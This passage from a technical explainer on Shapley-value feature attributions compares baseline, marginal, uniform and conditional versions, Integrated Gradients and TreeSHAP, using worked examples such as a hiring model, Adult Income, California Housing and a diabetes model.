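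- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change the attributions, provided the model, the explained input and the reference all change together.
- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature in the explained input alone can't lower its attribution.

Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six axioms, under some minor technical conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi's final statement omits efficiency, but its proof relies on a theorem that includes it. Without efficiency, a method that gave every feature zero would also qualify. The two new axioms are necessary because, as Sundararajan and Najmi note, infinitely many methods satisfy the other four when features can vary continuously.

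The proof turns each explanation into a cost-sharing problem. Affine scale invariance lets us shift every feature so that its reference value is zero, and flip its sign if the explained value is then negative. Linearity lets us write the model as the difference between two models whose outputs never fall when a feature rises. In each of these models, the features correspond to customers' demands and the output to the cost of meeting them. A 1999 theorem by Friedman and Moulin shows that only one way of sharing such costs satisfies the axioms.

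The shift in the first step works for any reference, so the theorem determines the attributions for a given reference but doesn't restrict which reference to use. For the cube at (5, 1), the axioms require attributions of 170 and 46 if the reference is (0, 0), and 215 and 0 if it is (0, 1).

Affine scale invariance keeps attributions the same under a change of units only if the reference is converted too, so it doesn't protect against an arbitrary zero. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the axiom with temperature, whose attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points per degree Celsius and the explained day is 20°C. With a reference of 0°C, temperature gets 40 points. It still gets 40 if an analyst converts everything to Fahrenheit, including the reference, which becomes 32°F. If the analyst converts the model and the data but leaves the reference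 at zero, temperature gets about 76 points, because 0°F is almost 18 Celsius degrees colder than 0°C. The gender example involves the same mistake.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose a reference useful because the reference can reflect the purpose of the explanation. A lender could, for instance, match the reference to the applicant on features the applicant can't change. They admit that this freedom burdens whoever must choose the reference and interpret the results, and that sometimes no reference is clearly better than another. For such cases they suggest averaging over random references. Chen and colleagues likewise prefer the marginal and conditional versions, partly because these avoid a fixed reference. In a linear model, however, averaging gives the same result as using a single reference, the mean row, which the analyst determines by choosing the dataset.

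### Integrated Gradients

Even with a fixed reference, baseline Shapley has a rival with a uniqueness theorem of its own. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, moves all the features together in a straight line from the reference to the explained input and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

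The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature i, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the explained input. Baseline Shapley instead switches each feature from its reference value to its value in the explained input in one jump. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by splitting every feature into many small steps and treating each step as a separate player. As the steps get smaller, the Shapley values of a smooth model approach Integrated Gradients.

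"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" shows that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms if proportionality replaces demand monotonicity. Proportionality applies when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, and it requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value. The model (x₁ + x₂)³ meets the first condition. Its derivative with respect to each feature is 3(x₁ + x₂)², which averages 36 along the line from (0, 0) to (5, 1). Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by each feature's value, so x₁ gets 180 and x₂ gets 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives them 170 and 46.

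Multiplying out the cube shows how the two methods divide the same 216:

$$x_1^3 + 3x_1^2x_2 + 3x_1x_2^2 + x_2^3 = 125 + 75 + 15 + 1$$

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both give the 125 to x₁ and the 1 to x₂. Baseline Shapley splits the 75 and the 15 equally. Integrated Gradients splits them in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two-thirds of the 75 and one-third of the 15.

Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional result slightly more principled here, but Integrated Gradients, which produces it, can violate demand monotonicity. For example, suppose the model is x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), with an output of 0 at the reference (0, 0), and x₂ stays at 1. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75, but the Integrated Gradients attribution to x₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.19, while the baseline Shapley attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Which behaviour matters more depends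 on the use. A bank that has to explain credit scores would probably find the falling attribution hard to justify.

Integrated Gradients also needs a differentiable model, which rules out tree ensembles. For an image with a black reference, it evaluates dimmed copies of the image, while baseline Shapley evaluates patchworks of black and original pixels, which look less like real images.

Neither theorem specifies which reference to use, and in this example the choice of reference affects the attribution to x₁ more than the choice of method. With the reference at (0, 0), the two methods' attributions differ by 10. Moving the reference to (0, 1) raises the attribution to 215 under both methods, an increase of 45 for baseline Shapley and 35 for Integrated Gradients.

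### References for text and physical quantities

Text has no obvious row of zeros or mean row, so someone has to write the reference. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explained the output of FinBERT, a language model that classifies the sentiment of financial text. They preferred baseline Shapley to Integrated Gradients because words are discrete, and converting them to continuous numbers may not preserve the relationships between them.

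The sentence they explained was about strong earnings for the quarter and scored about 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their reference sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored −0.04. The word "strong", which lines up with a blank in the reference, got an attribution of 0.95, while "earnings" got 0.05 and "for this quarter" got −0.02. The opening words got zero because they are the same in both sentences.

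Chen and Guo also prove that a phrase can't get a negative attribution if, in every context, it scores at least as high as its counterpart in the reference. This supports the positive result for "strong", but only in comparison with a blank. They note that "strong" and "solid" may not have a clear order, so the theorem might not apply if "solid" replaced the blank. Here the analysts judged which sentence was neutral, although other researchers have tried to compute neutral references.

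With physical quantities, zero has a fixed meaning, but it may describe an impossible or misleading situation. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley explanations for neural operators, which are models that learn to solve physical equations. One model predicts fluid pressure in a porous material from a map of permeability, which measures how easily the fluid can pass. Each cell of the map is a feature. Another model covers diffusion–sorption, in which a substance spreads through a material that retains some of it.

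For both models they compared a zero reference with one that fills every absent cell with the mean of the sample. They trained a separate explainer for each reference and measured its faithfulness on 10,000 random coalitions. The score is an R², which is 1 if adding up the attributions of the known cells perfectly predicts how far v(S) lies from v(∅). These are the median scores:

| Model and number of cells | Zero reference | Mean reference |
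|---|---|---|
| Porous flow, 64 | 0.904 | 0.963 |
| Porous flow, 1,024 | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Diffusion–sorption, 64 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion–sorption, 1,024 | 0.994 | 0.915 |

Stiller and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference doesn't meaningfully affect faithfulness. The mean reference scores higher in three rows and lower in the fourth. But the choice did change the attributions. With 1,024 cells, the median correlation between the maps for the two references was −0.24 for porous flow and −0.02 for diffusion–sorption, so a cell's attribution under one reference was almost no help in predicting its attribution under the other.

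The maps for the two references can be unrelated even when both score high on faithfulness, because each score uses the value function for its own reference. In a linear model, the formula w_i(x_i − r_i) would get a perfect score for every reference, however much the attributions differed. Faithfulness can therefore reveal a poor approximation to the Shapley values, but it can't show that the analyst chose the right reference.

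The physics explains much of the difference for porous flow. A cell with zero permeability blocks the fluid. In the sample that Stiller and colleagues show, the attributions under the zero reference are concentrated around the point whose pressure the model predicts, because those cells control whether fluid can reach it. Under the mean reference, fluid can pass through every cell, and the whole map contributes. But in a model of heat, zero means no heat, and the mean of a sample is often close to zero.

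Stiller and colleagues advise analysts to report the reference together with the attributions, since different references answer different questions. They also recommend a mean reference for quantities such as permeability or density, where zero is not admissible. Yet their main experiments used zero, their default, for porous flow because they consider it the easiest reference to interpret and to compare across samples. An analyst can apply the advice about permeability without knowing the model's inner workings, which partly answers the difficulty that Geada and colleagues raised. The advice rules out zero but leaves open whether to use the mean of the sample or the mean of the training data. Stiller and colleagues used the training mean for their models of air and fluid flow around obstacles.

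## The Adult Income model under uniform and independent distributions

An analyst who averages over many references still has to decide how often each value should appear among them. In the strict hiring model, switching from draws from the data to uniform draws, which make every value in a feature's range equally likely, raised the attribution to male from 0.05 to 0.375. Merrick and Taly found a larger change in a model trained on real data.

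### A person with no capital gain

The model predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Merrick and Taly trained it on the public Adult Income dataset using gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They kept the five most important features: relationship (the person's role in the household), capital gain, education level, marital status and age.

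They wanted to explain a low score because this resembles explaining why a lender turned someone down. From a random sample of people with scores between 0.01 and 0.1, they chose one with a strikingly high education level. This person's score is about 0.06. Their capital gain is zero, as it is for over 90% of people in the dataset.

| Source of missing values | Reference prediction | Relationship | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Age |
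|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (marginal) | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Product of marginals | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 0.82 | 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

With references from the data, marital status is the main reason for the low score. With uniform references, almost everything falls on capital gain.

Capital gain has a wide range, so a uniform draw is almost never exactly zero and is usually large. The model gives very high scores to people with large gains, which is why the reference prediction is 0.82 although the average for real people is 0.24. When capital gain joins a coalition, its value drops from a large amount to zero, and the score drops too.

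Independence between the features does not explain the −0.79. The product of marginals also draws each feature independently, but it keeps zero capital gain as common as it is in the data, and the Shapley value for capital gain is again −0.03.

Uniform draws don't always change the result this much. Merrick and Taly also explained a prediction of 210 bike rentals for one hour. Temperature accounts for 47 rentals with references from the data and 60 with uniform references. The hour of the day accounts for 3 either way, and the other three attributions change by at most 5. Every hour of the day occurs about equally often in the data, so uniform draws of that feature resemble real ones. Capital gain is an extreme case because most people's values are at one end of a long and nearly empty range.

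### What the average over the data hides

A reader could infer from the average of −0.03 that capital gain hardly matters to the model. To examine the values that make up this average, Merrick and Taly computed baseline Shapley values for this person against references from the data, one at a time. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the references by the attributions they produced. They arbitrarily chose to use five groups, as a compromise between a short summary and a precise one.

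| Group | Share of references | Average prediction | Relationship | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.03 |

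Group 3 consists of references with high capital gains and scores near 1. Against them, capital gain gets −0.70, which is close to the uniform result. The group makes up 4.4% of the references, so it contributes 0.044 × −0.70, or −0.031, to the marginal average. This is practically all of the average's −0.03.

In the education column, the overall attribution is −0.01, but it combines −0.15 in group 1 and −0.47 in group 5 with 0.08 in group 4. Education therefore counts against this person in some comparisons and in their favour in another. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on their mean, since positive and negative values can cancel out.

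More than half of the references are in group 2, whose members score about as low as the person does. Comparing the person with them explains very little, and Merrick and Taly call these references irrelevant.

The uniform attributions therefore correctly show that a large capital gain leads to a very high score in this model, but they show little else. Someone with this person's education who wants to know why their score is low would learn more from group 1, where marital status, relationship and education all matter.

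### Arguments for and against uniform draws

Uniform draws make every value in a feature's range equally likely, so two features get equal attributions if they are interchangeable in the model, have the same range and take the same value in the explained input. The strict hiring model meets these conditions, and Merrick and Taly regard its equal attributions of 0.375 as intuitively correct. They object that both the data distribution and the product of marginals attribute too little to features whose values are common. Uniform draws also require only the features' ranges, so an auditor could use them without access to the training data.

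Theoretical work still uses uniform draws for convenience. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) assumes uniform, independent features throughout, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) assumes independent features and includes uniform draws as one case. Applied papers can be harder to interpret. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that Lundberg and Lee understood IME, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, as drawing from the training data, while Merrick and Taly understood it as drawing uniformly.

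Critics of uniform draws object mainly that they create unrealistic inputs. For instance, drawing relationship and marital status independently can produce a husband who has never married. The product of marginals can produce such combinations too, but uniform draws also make rare values common. Chen and colleagues suggest that marginal Shapley may be more popular because it assumes only that the known features are independent of the missing ones, and preserves the dependence among the missing features.

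Uniform draws also depend on how the analyst records a feature. The earlier credit model adds 2 points for every €1,000 of income. If incomes in the data run from €1,000 to €100,000, uniform draws have a mean of €50,500. An applicant who earns €30,000 is €20,500 below that mean, so income gets −41 points.

Now suppose the dataset records the logarithm of income, as is common for incomes, and the model converts it back so that every prediction stays the same. Uniform draws of the logarithm make incomes between €1,000 and €10,000 as common as those between €10,000 and €100,000. For a range from a to b, their mean income is

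$$\frac{b-a}{\ln b - \ln a} = \frac{100{,}000 - 1{,}000}{\ln 100} \approx 21{,}500$$

and income gets about +17 points. The table below adds a second range, for the case where one person earning €200,000 joins the dataset.

| Range of incomes | Uniform on income | Uniform on log income |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 to €100,000 | −41 | +17 |
| €1,000 to €200,000 | −141 | −15 |

The applicant's income and the model are the same in all four cases. Converting euros to dollars would not change the explanation, but taking a logarithm would, because it stretches one part of the income range and squeezes another. Reference incomes drawn from the data avoid this problem because they come from the same people however the dataset records income. Adding one high earner to a large dataset would also barely change the mean of these incomes.

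Štrumbelj and Kononenko defined their method for features with a finite list of values, where "equally likely" has a clear meaning once the list is fixed. But the list can also be arbitrary. Suppose a housing dataset has one category for inland homes and four for homes near water. With uniform draws, a fifth of the references are inland. If the analyst merges the four waterside categories into one, half of the references are inland.

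Uniform draws seem easiest to defend when the goal is to explain the rule of a model with a few yes-or-no features. For a feature such as capital gain, the result depends heavily on the largest value that happens to be in the data.

### Independent features with any frequencies

Because uniform draws and the product of marginals both make the features independent, one formula covers both for the strict hiring model. Merrick and Taly don't give it, but it takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p be the probability that a reference is male and q the probability that a reference lifts well. For a man who lifts well, the four coalition values are

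$$v(\varnothing) = pq, \qquad v(M) = q, \qquad v(L) = p, \qquad v(ML) = 1$$

Male adds q − pq if it comes first and 1 − p if it comes second. The average is

$$\phi_M = \frac{(1-p)(1+q)}{2}$$

and the same steps for good lifter give

$$\phi_L = \frac{(1-q)(1+p)}{2}$$

These formulas give the product-of-marginals attributions of 0.075 and 0.475 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, and the uniform attributions of 0.375 each when p and q are both 0.5. If p and q are each 0 or 1, every reference is the same, so the formulas give the baseline Shapley values.

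Subtracting one formula from the other leaves

$$\phi_L - \phi_M = p - q$$

Being a good lifter therefore gets more credit than being male whenever men are more common than good lifters, and the order reverses at p = q. Suppose the company recruited from a weightlifting club where half the members are men and nine in ten lift well, with the two features independent. With the same model, the same man would then get 0.475 for being male and 0.075 for lifting well. Because the features are independent, conditional Shapley would show the same reversal.

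### From a single score to an interval

An analyst rarely knows p and q exactly. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) treat each attribution as a function of the unknown probabilities. They assume that features are independent and that both the features and the model's output are either 0 or 1.

Under these assumptions, the attribution is always a polynomial in which no probability is squared or raised to a higher power. Each coalition value is a sum of products of probabilities, and each missing feature appears once in each product. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts these sums with fixed weights. For the hiring model, multiplying out the formula for male gives (1 − p + q − pq)/2.

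Cifuentes and colleagues illustrate this with a model of three features, x, y and z, that accepts an input if at most one of them is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0), the attribution to z is

$$\phi_z = \tfrac{1}{6}\,p_z\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_xp_y)$$

where each p is the probability that the feature equals 1. If all the probabilities are 1/2 except p_z, which is 3/4, z gets 0.25 while x and y get about 0.19 each. If p_z falls to 1/4, z gets 0.08 and the others get 0.15. So z moves from the highest attribution to the lowest because the value 1 has become rarer for that feature.

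The analyst can give a range for each probability instead of a single value, and then find the lowest and highest attributions that the ranges allow. Cifuentes and colleagues call the interval between these two attributions a SHAP interval. If one probability changes while the others stay fixed, the attribution changes linearly, so it is highest at one end of that probability's range and lowest at the other. The analyst therefore only needs to check the combinations in which every probability is at one end of its range.

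For the hiring model, suppose p is between 0.8 and 0.95 and q is between 0.4 and 0.6. There are four corners:

| p (male) | q (good lifter) | Attribution to male | Attribution to good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.035 | 0.585 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The attribution ranges from 0.035 to 0.16 for male and from 0.36 to 0.585 for good lifter. Male's attribution varies by a factor of more than four, but good lifter's is larger by at least 0.2 everywhere in the region. If p and q could both lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, either feature could have the larger attribution.

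These intervals allow for unknown frequencies but not for dependence between the features. In the original pool of ten applicants, p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, both well inside the ranges, yet the conditional Shapley value for male was 0.028, below the interval.

### Why the interval is hard to compute

The number of corners doubles with each added feature, so eight features have 256 corners and thirty have more than a billion. Cifuentes and colleagues proved that deciding whether an attribution can reach a given threshold is NP-complete, even for decision trees, so a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. A proposed corner is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds a suitable one quickly in every case. However, a fast algorithm can compute the attribution itself for a decision tree and one known set of probabilities.

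The proof turns vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a question about attributions. The problem is to choose at most k points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. Cifuentes and colleagues represent each point by a feature whose probability is 0 if the point is chosen and 1 otherwise. They design the model so that each untouched link lowers the attribution a lot and each additional chosen point lowers it a little. The attribution can then reach the threshold only if k points are enough to touch every link.

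It is just as hard to decide whether an attribution can change sign or be zero within the region. One corner where the claim fails is enough to refute that one feature always ranks at least as high as another, but confirming the claim can require checking every corner.

### Rankings in the California Housing data

Cifuentes and colleagues trained a decision tree on the 20,640 rows of the California Housing dataset to predict whether the median house value in a row is above average. They converted seven numerical features to 0 or 1 by splitting each at its mean, and coded location as inland or not. With eight binary features, checking every combination of values is still practical. The tree was right 80% of the time.

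To simulate an analyst with limited data, they drew five samples of the same size and calculated how often each feature equalled 1 in each sample. The range for each probability was the median of the five results plus or minus their standard deviation. They repeated this with different sample sizes and computed intervals for 20 randomly chosen rows.

For one row, location and median income were the top two features throughout. With samples of 0.4% of the data, or about 80 rows, the two features' intervals overlapped, and median income came first at 4 of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4%, the intervals no longer overlapped, so location was certain to come first.

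Two features' intervals can overlap even when their order is certain, because the features may reach their extremes at different corners. In the smaller samples, the interval for housing age overlapped those for longitude, latitude and population, but housing age never ranked below any of them. Cifuentes and colleagues established this by checking the difference between two attributions at every corner. This difference is a polynomial of the same kind, so its extremes are also at corners. The order of latitude and longitude did vary. Even with samples of 6.4%, latitude ranked below longitude at 179 corners.

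With samples of 6.4%, the top three features or their order could still change for four of the 20 rows. Even with samples of 12.8%, the full ranking could change for ten rows. These counts use a range of one standard deviation either side, which is fairly narrow, and a wider range would put more rankings in doubt. However, a change among the lowest-ranked features may make no practical difference.

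Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge there is no reason to expect independent features in this dataset. Longitude and latitude, for example, are related by the shape of California. They suggest adding known constraints, such as a typical price for seaside plots, and keeping only the combinations that satisfy them. But they note that attributions can become intractable even for trivial models under simple kinds of dependence. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), however, gives fast algorithms for the marginal and baseline versions. They work for several types of model when the data follow a hidden Markov model, in which features depend on one another through a sequence of unobserved states. These algorithms compute attributions for a single known distribution rather than an interval over many.

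### Intervals with a fixed reference distribution

Other researchers have computed intervals for Shapley values by treating the model's outputs, rather than the reference distribution, as uncertain. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov, 2021) starts from class probabilities that are imprecise because training data are limited. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how far attributions could change if a few more training cases with unknown outcomes were added.

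In a decision tree, each final branch, or leaf, outputs the share of its training cases that belong to the predicted class. If 20 of a leaf's 60 cases belong to that class, its output is 1/3. One more case could change this to 20/61 or 21/61. Zhu and colleagues let the extra cases fall in whichever leaves would change an attribution most. For a patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic, adding two cases produced attributions that ranged in size from 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index, and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. Either blood glucose or body mass index could therefore have the largest attribution, but both stayed well above age.

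These intervals are much easier to compute than those of Cifuentes and colleagues. With the tree's structure and the reference distribution fixed, an attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. For a single tree, a simple procedure finds the exact limits by placing one extra case at a time where it has the most effect. The reference distribution determines the weights, so a different background could move even a narrow interval for glucose.

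## The diabetes model under the conditional distribution

Conditional Shapley was easy to calculate for the ten applicants to the moving company because several of them shared each value. It is harder with medical data, since few patients have exactly the same blood pressure and fewer still match on several measurements at once. Sundararajan and Najmi studied this problem with a diabetes model.

### Seven features that the model doesn't use

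The dataset covers 442 diabetes patients and has ten features: age, sex, body mass index (BMI), average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, s1 to s6. The model predicts how far the disease has progressed after a year. Sundararajan and Najmi trained it on three-quarters of the data with Lasso regression, a way of fitting linear models that sets many coefficients to zero. Only three features had nonzero coefficients: 399 for BMI, 291 for s5 and 4.9 for blood pressure. The model explained 35% of the variance in the outcome.

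Baseline Shapley gives zero to the seven features that the model doesn't use: age, sex and five of the serum measurements. Sundararajan and Najmi computed attributions for 20 patients with both methods, using the training data as the distribution for conditional Shapley. Conditional Shapley gave nonzero attributions to all seven features. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such attributions could lead a fairness auditor to believe that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't.

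### Keeping only the patients who match

Sundararajan and Najmi rewrote conditional Shapley on the training data as a procedure that deletes rows:

1. Start with all the rows and average the model's predictions for them.
2. Take the first feature in some order and delete every row whose value differs from the explained patient's.
3. Average the predictions for the remaining rows, and credit the change in the average to that feature.
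4. Continue with the next feature, using only the rows that are left, until every feature has had its turn.
5. Repeat for the other orders and average each feature's credits.

Rows drop out of the average as features join, and they don't return. If no other patient shares any of the explained patient's ten values, all the other rows drop out at step 2, whichever feature comes first. The average then moves from the overall mean to the patient's own prediction, so in each order the first feature gets the whole difference and the other nine get nothing. Each feature comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each ends up with a tenth of the difference. For a patient with a prediction of 200 and an overall mean of 150, every feature would get 5 points, whether its coefficient is 399 or zero. The unused feature x in the y² model got half the credit for the same reason.

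The diabetes data contain some repeated values, especially for sex, so the attributions did differ between features. But Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. The noise hardly changes any prediction, but it stops the rows from matching. The procedure also relies on the explained patient being in the dataset. For a new patient with a value that nobody else has, there would be no rows left to average.

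Matching can also reverse the sign of an attribution. Another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples has the model 100x + y and three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, yet y gets about +16.1 when the explained input is (1, 0) and about −7.9 when it is (1, 1). The average output is 67.3 over all three rows. It rises to 100 when y = 0, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, and falls to 51 when y = 1. A reader who saw only these attributions would probably think that raising y lowers the output.

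### How close counts as a match

One remedy is smoothing, which accepts rows that nearly match. Sundararajan and Najmi counted two patients as close on a feature if their values differed by less than a set fraction of its standard deviation. They tried fractions of 0.1 and 0.2 but could not say how much smoothing is right. The attributions changed with the fraction, including those of s2, which the model doesn't use.

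Chen and colleagues describe the same remedy for a person who is 5.879 feet tall, which is to accept anyone within 0.025 feet of that height rather than require an exact match. They object that the analyst has to define similarity, and that even with some tolerance, very few rows may match on many features at once.

A very wide tolerance is as uninformative as a very narrow one. If it is so wide that all the patients match one another, learning a feature removes no rows, so the average stays at the overall mean for every coalition except the full one, for which we use the patient's actual prediction. The last feature to join then gets the whole difference between that prediction and the mean, and averaging over the orders again gives each feature a tenth of it. Only tolerances in between give informative attributions. An analyst could choose the tolerance whose averages best predict the model's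 output for other patients, but the best tolerance with one known feature is unlikely to be the best with nine.

### Does linearity fail?

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional Shapley violates linearity, the axiom that attributions for a sum of models should equal the sum of the models' attributions. They take the y² model, a model that outputs x, and the sum of the two. They again explain the row (5, 5), which has a probability close to zero.

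| Row (x, y) | Probability | y² | x | y² + x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | almost 0 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| (1, 1) | almost 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | almost 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

When y² is treated as a model of y alone, y gets the full 22.5. It gets nothing from the second model, which is treated as a model of x alone. In the sum of the two models, either feature identifies the row, so x and y share the difference of 26.5 equally. y therefore gets 13.25, rather than the 22.5 that comes from adding its separate attributions.

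But the calculation changes the set of players along the way. The first two games have one player each and the third has two. If both features take part in all three games, the attributions add up:

| Model | Attribution to x | Attribution to y |
|---|---|---|
| y² | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x | 2 | 2 |
| y² + x | 13.25 | 13.25 |

Linearity holds as long as the players stay the same. The average of a sum over any set of rows is the sum of the averages, so the value functions add up, and so do the Shapley values computed from them.

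Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity on the diabetes data too, for an ensemble of just two trees of depth two. The failures probably arose because each tree's game included only the features in that tree, which can number at most three. If every game had included all ten features as players, the two trees' attributions would have added up to the ensemble's here as well, because the rows that match a patient don't depend on the model.

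The example does reveal a difficulty, in that someone has to decide which features are players. With marginal Shapley values, this choice hardly matters for features the model doesn't use, because adding one gives it an attribution of zero and leaves the others unchanged. With conditional Shapley values, adding an unused feature can change the other attributions, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) proved for a dataset with two identical columns in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

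Their formulas can be applied to the strict hiring model, which accepts only men who lift well. Conditional Shapley gave the explained man 0.028 for being male and 0.472 for lifting well. If the company's records contain the lifting result twice and both columns are players, male gets 0.019 and each lifting column gets 0.241. The two columns together get 0.481, slightly more than the single column did, although the duplicate adds no information. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers just because one included a redundant column.

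*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a paper that compares marginal and conditional Shapley values, shows the effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. BMI's marginal Shapley value was therefore zero. When BMI was included as a fifth player in the conditional calculation, it received a nonzero value, and the relative importance of the other four features fell.

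### Several versions of the conditional distribution

An analyst can assume that the data follow a particular distribution instead of looking for matching rows. This is usually a multivariate Gaussian, which requires only the features' means and covariances. If two features both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ, then learning that one equals 1 changes the expected value of the other from 0 to ρ.

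Suppose a simplified diabetes model adds 20 points for each standard deviation of BMI and uses nothing else. A patient is one standard deviation above the mean on BMI and on an unused serum measurement. If the serum measurement joins first, the expected prediction rises by 20ρ. If it joins second, nothing changes, because BMI is already known. Its attribution is therefore

$$\phi_{\text{serum}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 20\rho = 10\rho$$

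and BMI gets 20 − 10ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the serum measurement gets 5 points and BMI gets 15. If the analyst instead looked for exact matches and found none, each feature would get 10 points whatever the correlation. Both results go by the name of conditional Shapley, and marginal Shapley would give 0 and 20.

Correlation can also change the sign of an attribution for a feature that the model does use. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) explains the function −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with Gaussian features of mean 0 and variance 1.

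| Features | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |

The correlations in the second row are 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, 0.75 between x₂ and x₃, and 0.5 between x₁ and x₃. Learning that x₁ is 1 lowers the expected output by 2 directly, but it also suggests that x₂ is about 0.9 and x₃ about 0.5, which together add 1.6, for a net effect of −0.4. Marginal Shapley would give the first row's values for both rows, since the function and the means are the same.

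Real data are rarely Gaussian, and researchers have proposed several other estimators. Chen and colleagues' survey describes the main ones:

- Copulas: Aas, Jullum and Løland offered a Gaussian copula as an alternative to the plain Gaussian. It lets each feature keep its own distribution and uses the Gaussian only for the dependence between features. It can be badly biased if that assumption is wrong.
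- Generative models: Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to produce plausible values for any set of missing features, and averaged the model's predictions over them. The network has to learn a separate distribution for every possible coalition, which makes it hard to check.
- Surrogate models: Frye and colleagues also trained a second model to reproduce the first one's predictions while random features are hidden. The output of this second model serves directly as v(S). It is simpler to train and was more accurate in practice.

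Chen and colleagues consider generative and surrogate models the most promising. But outside synthetic data nobody knows the true conditional averages, so it is difficult to measure how accurate any of these estimators is.

One version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, needs no background dataset because it uses the training-row counts stored in the tree. When the tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch for the explained input. When the tree splits on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. Sundararajan and Najmi found the assumption behind this unclear and asked Scott Lundberg, who replied that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

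That distribution isn't the conditional distribution of the data. Suppose a tree for the strict hiring model splits on gender first and then, for men, on lifting ability. If we know only that the applicant lifts well, nine-tenths of the weight goes to the branch for men and one-tenth to the branch for women, so v(L) is 0.9, but the true conditional value is 1. If we know only that the applicant is male, the tree gives 5/9, which is correct.

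| Method | Attribution to male | Attribution to good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, exact matches | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Tree that splits on gender first | 0.078 | 0.422 |
| Tree that splits on lifting first | 0 | 0.500 |

The tree in the last row applies the same rule with its splits in the opposite order. Its branch for women who lift well contains no training rows and so has no weight. A learning algorithm wouldn't normally create an empty branch, but the comparison shows that the result depends on the order of the splits as well as on the data and the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues therefore class this version of TreeSHAP as a biased estimate of conditional Shapley. Kumar and colleagues add that it can't credit a feature that appears in none of the trees, since the trees hold no information about it. For the males-only model, it would give lifting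 ability zero, as the marginal version does.

### The causal argument for marginal draws

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that better estimates of the conditional distribution solve the wrong problem. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers that someone enters into the computer. The two normally agree, but an analyst can enter a BMI of 25 for a patient whose BMI is 32 and leave the other nine numbers alone. This changes the model's input without changing the patient's body or other measurements.

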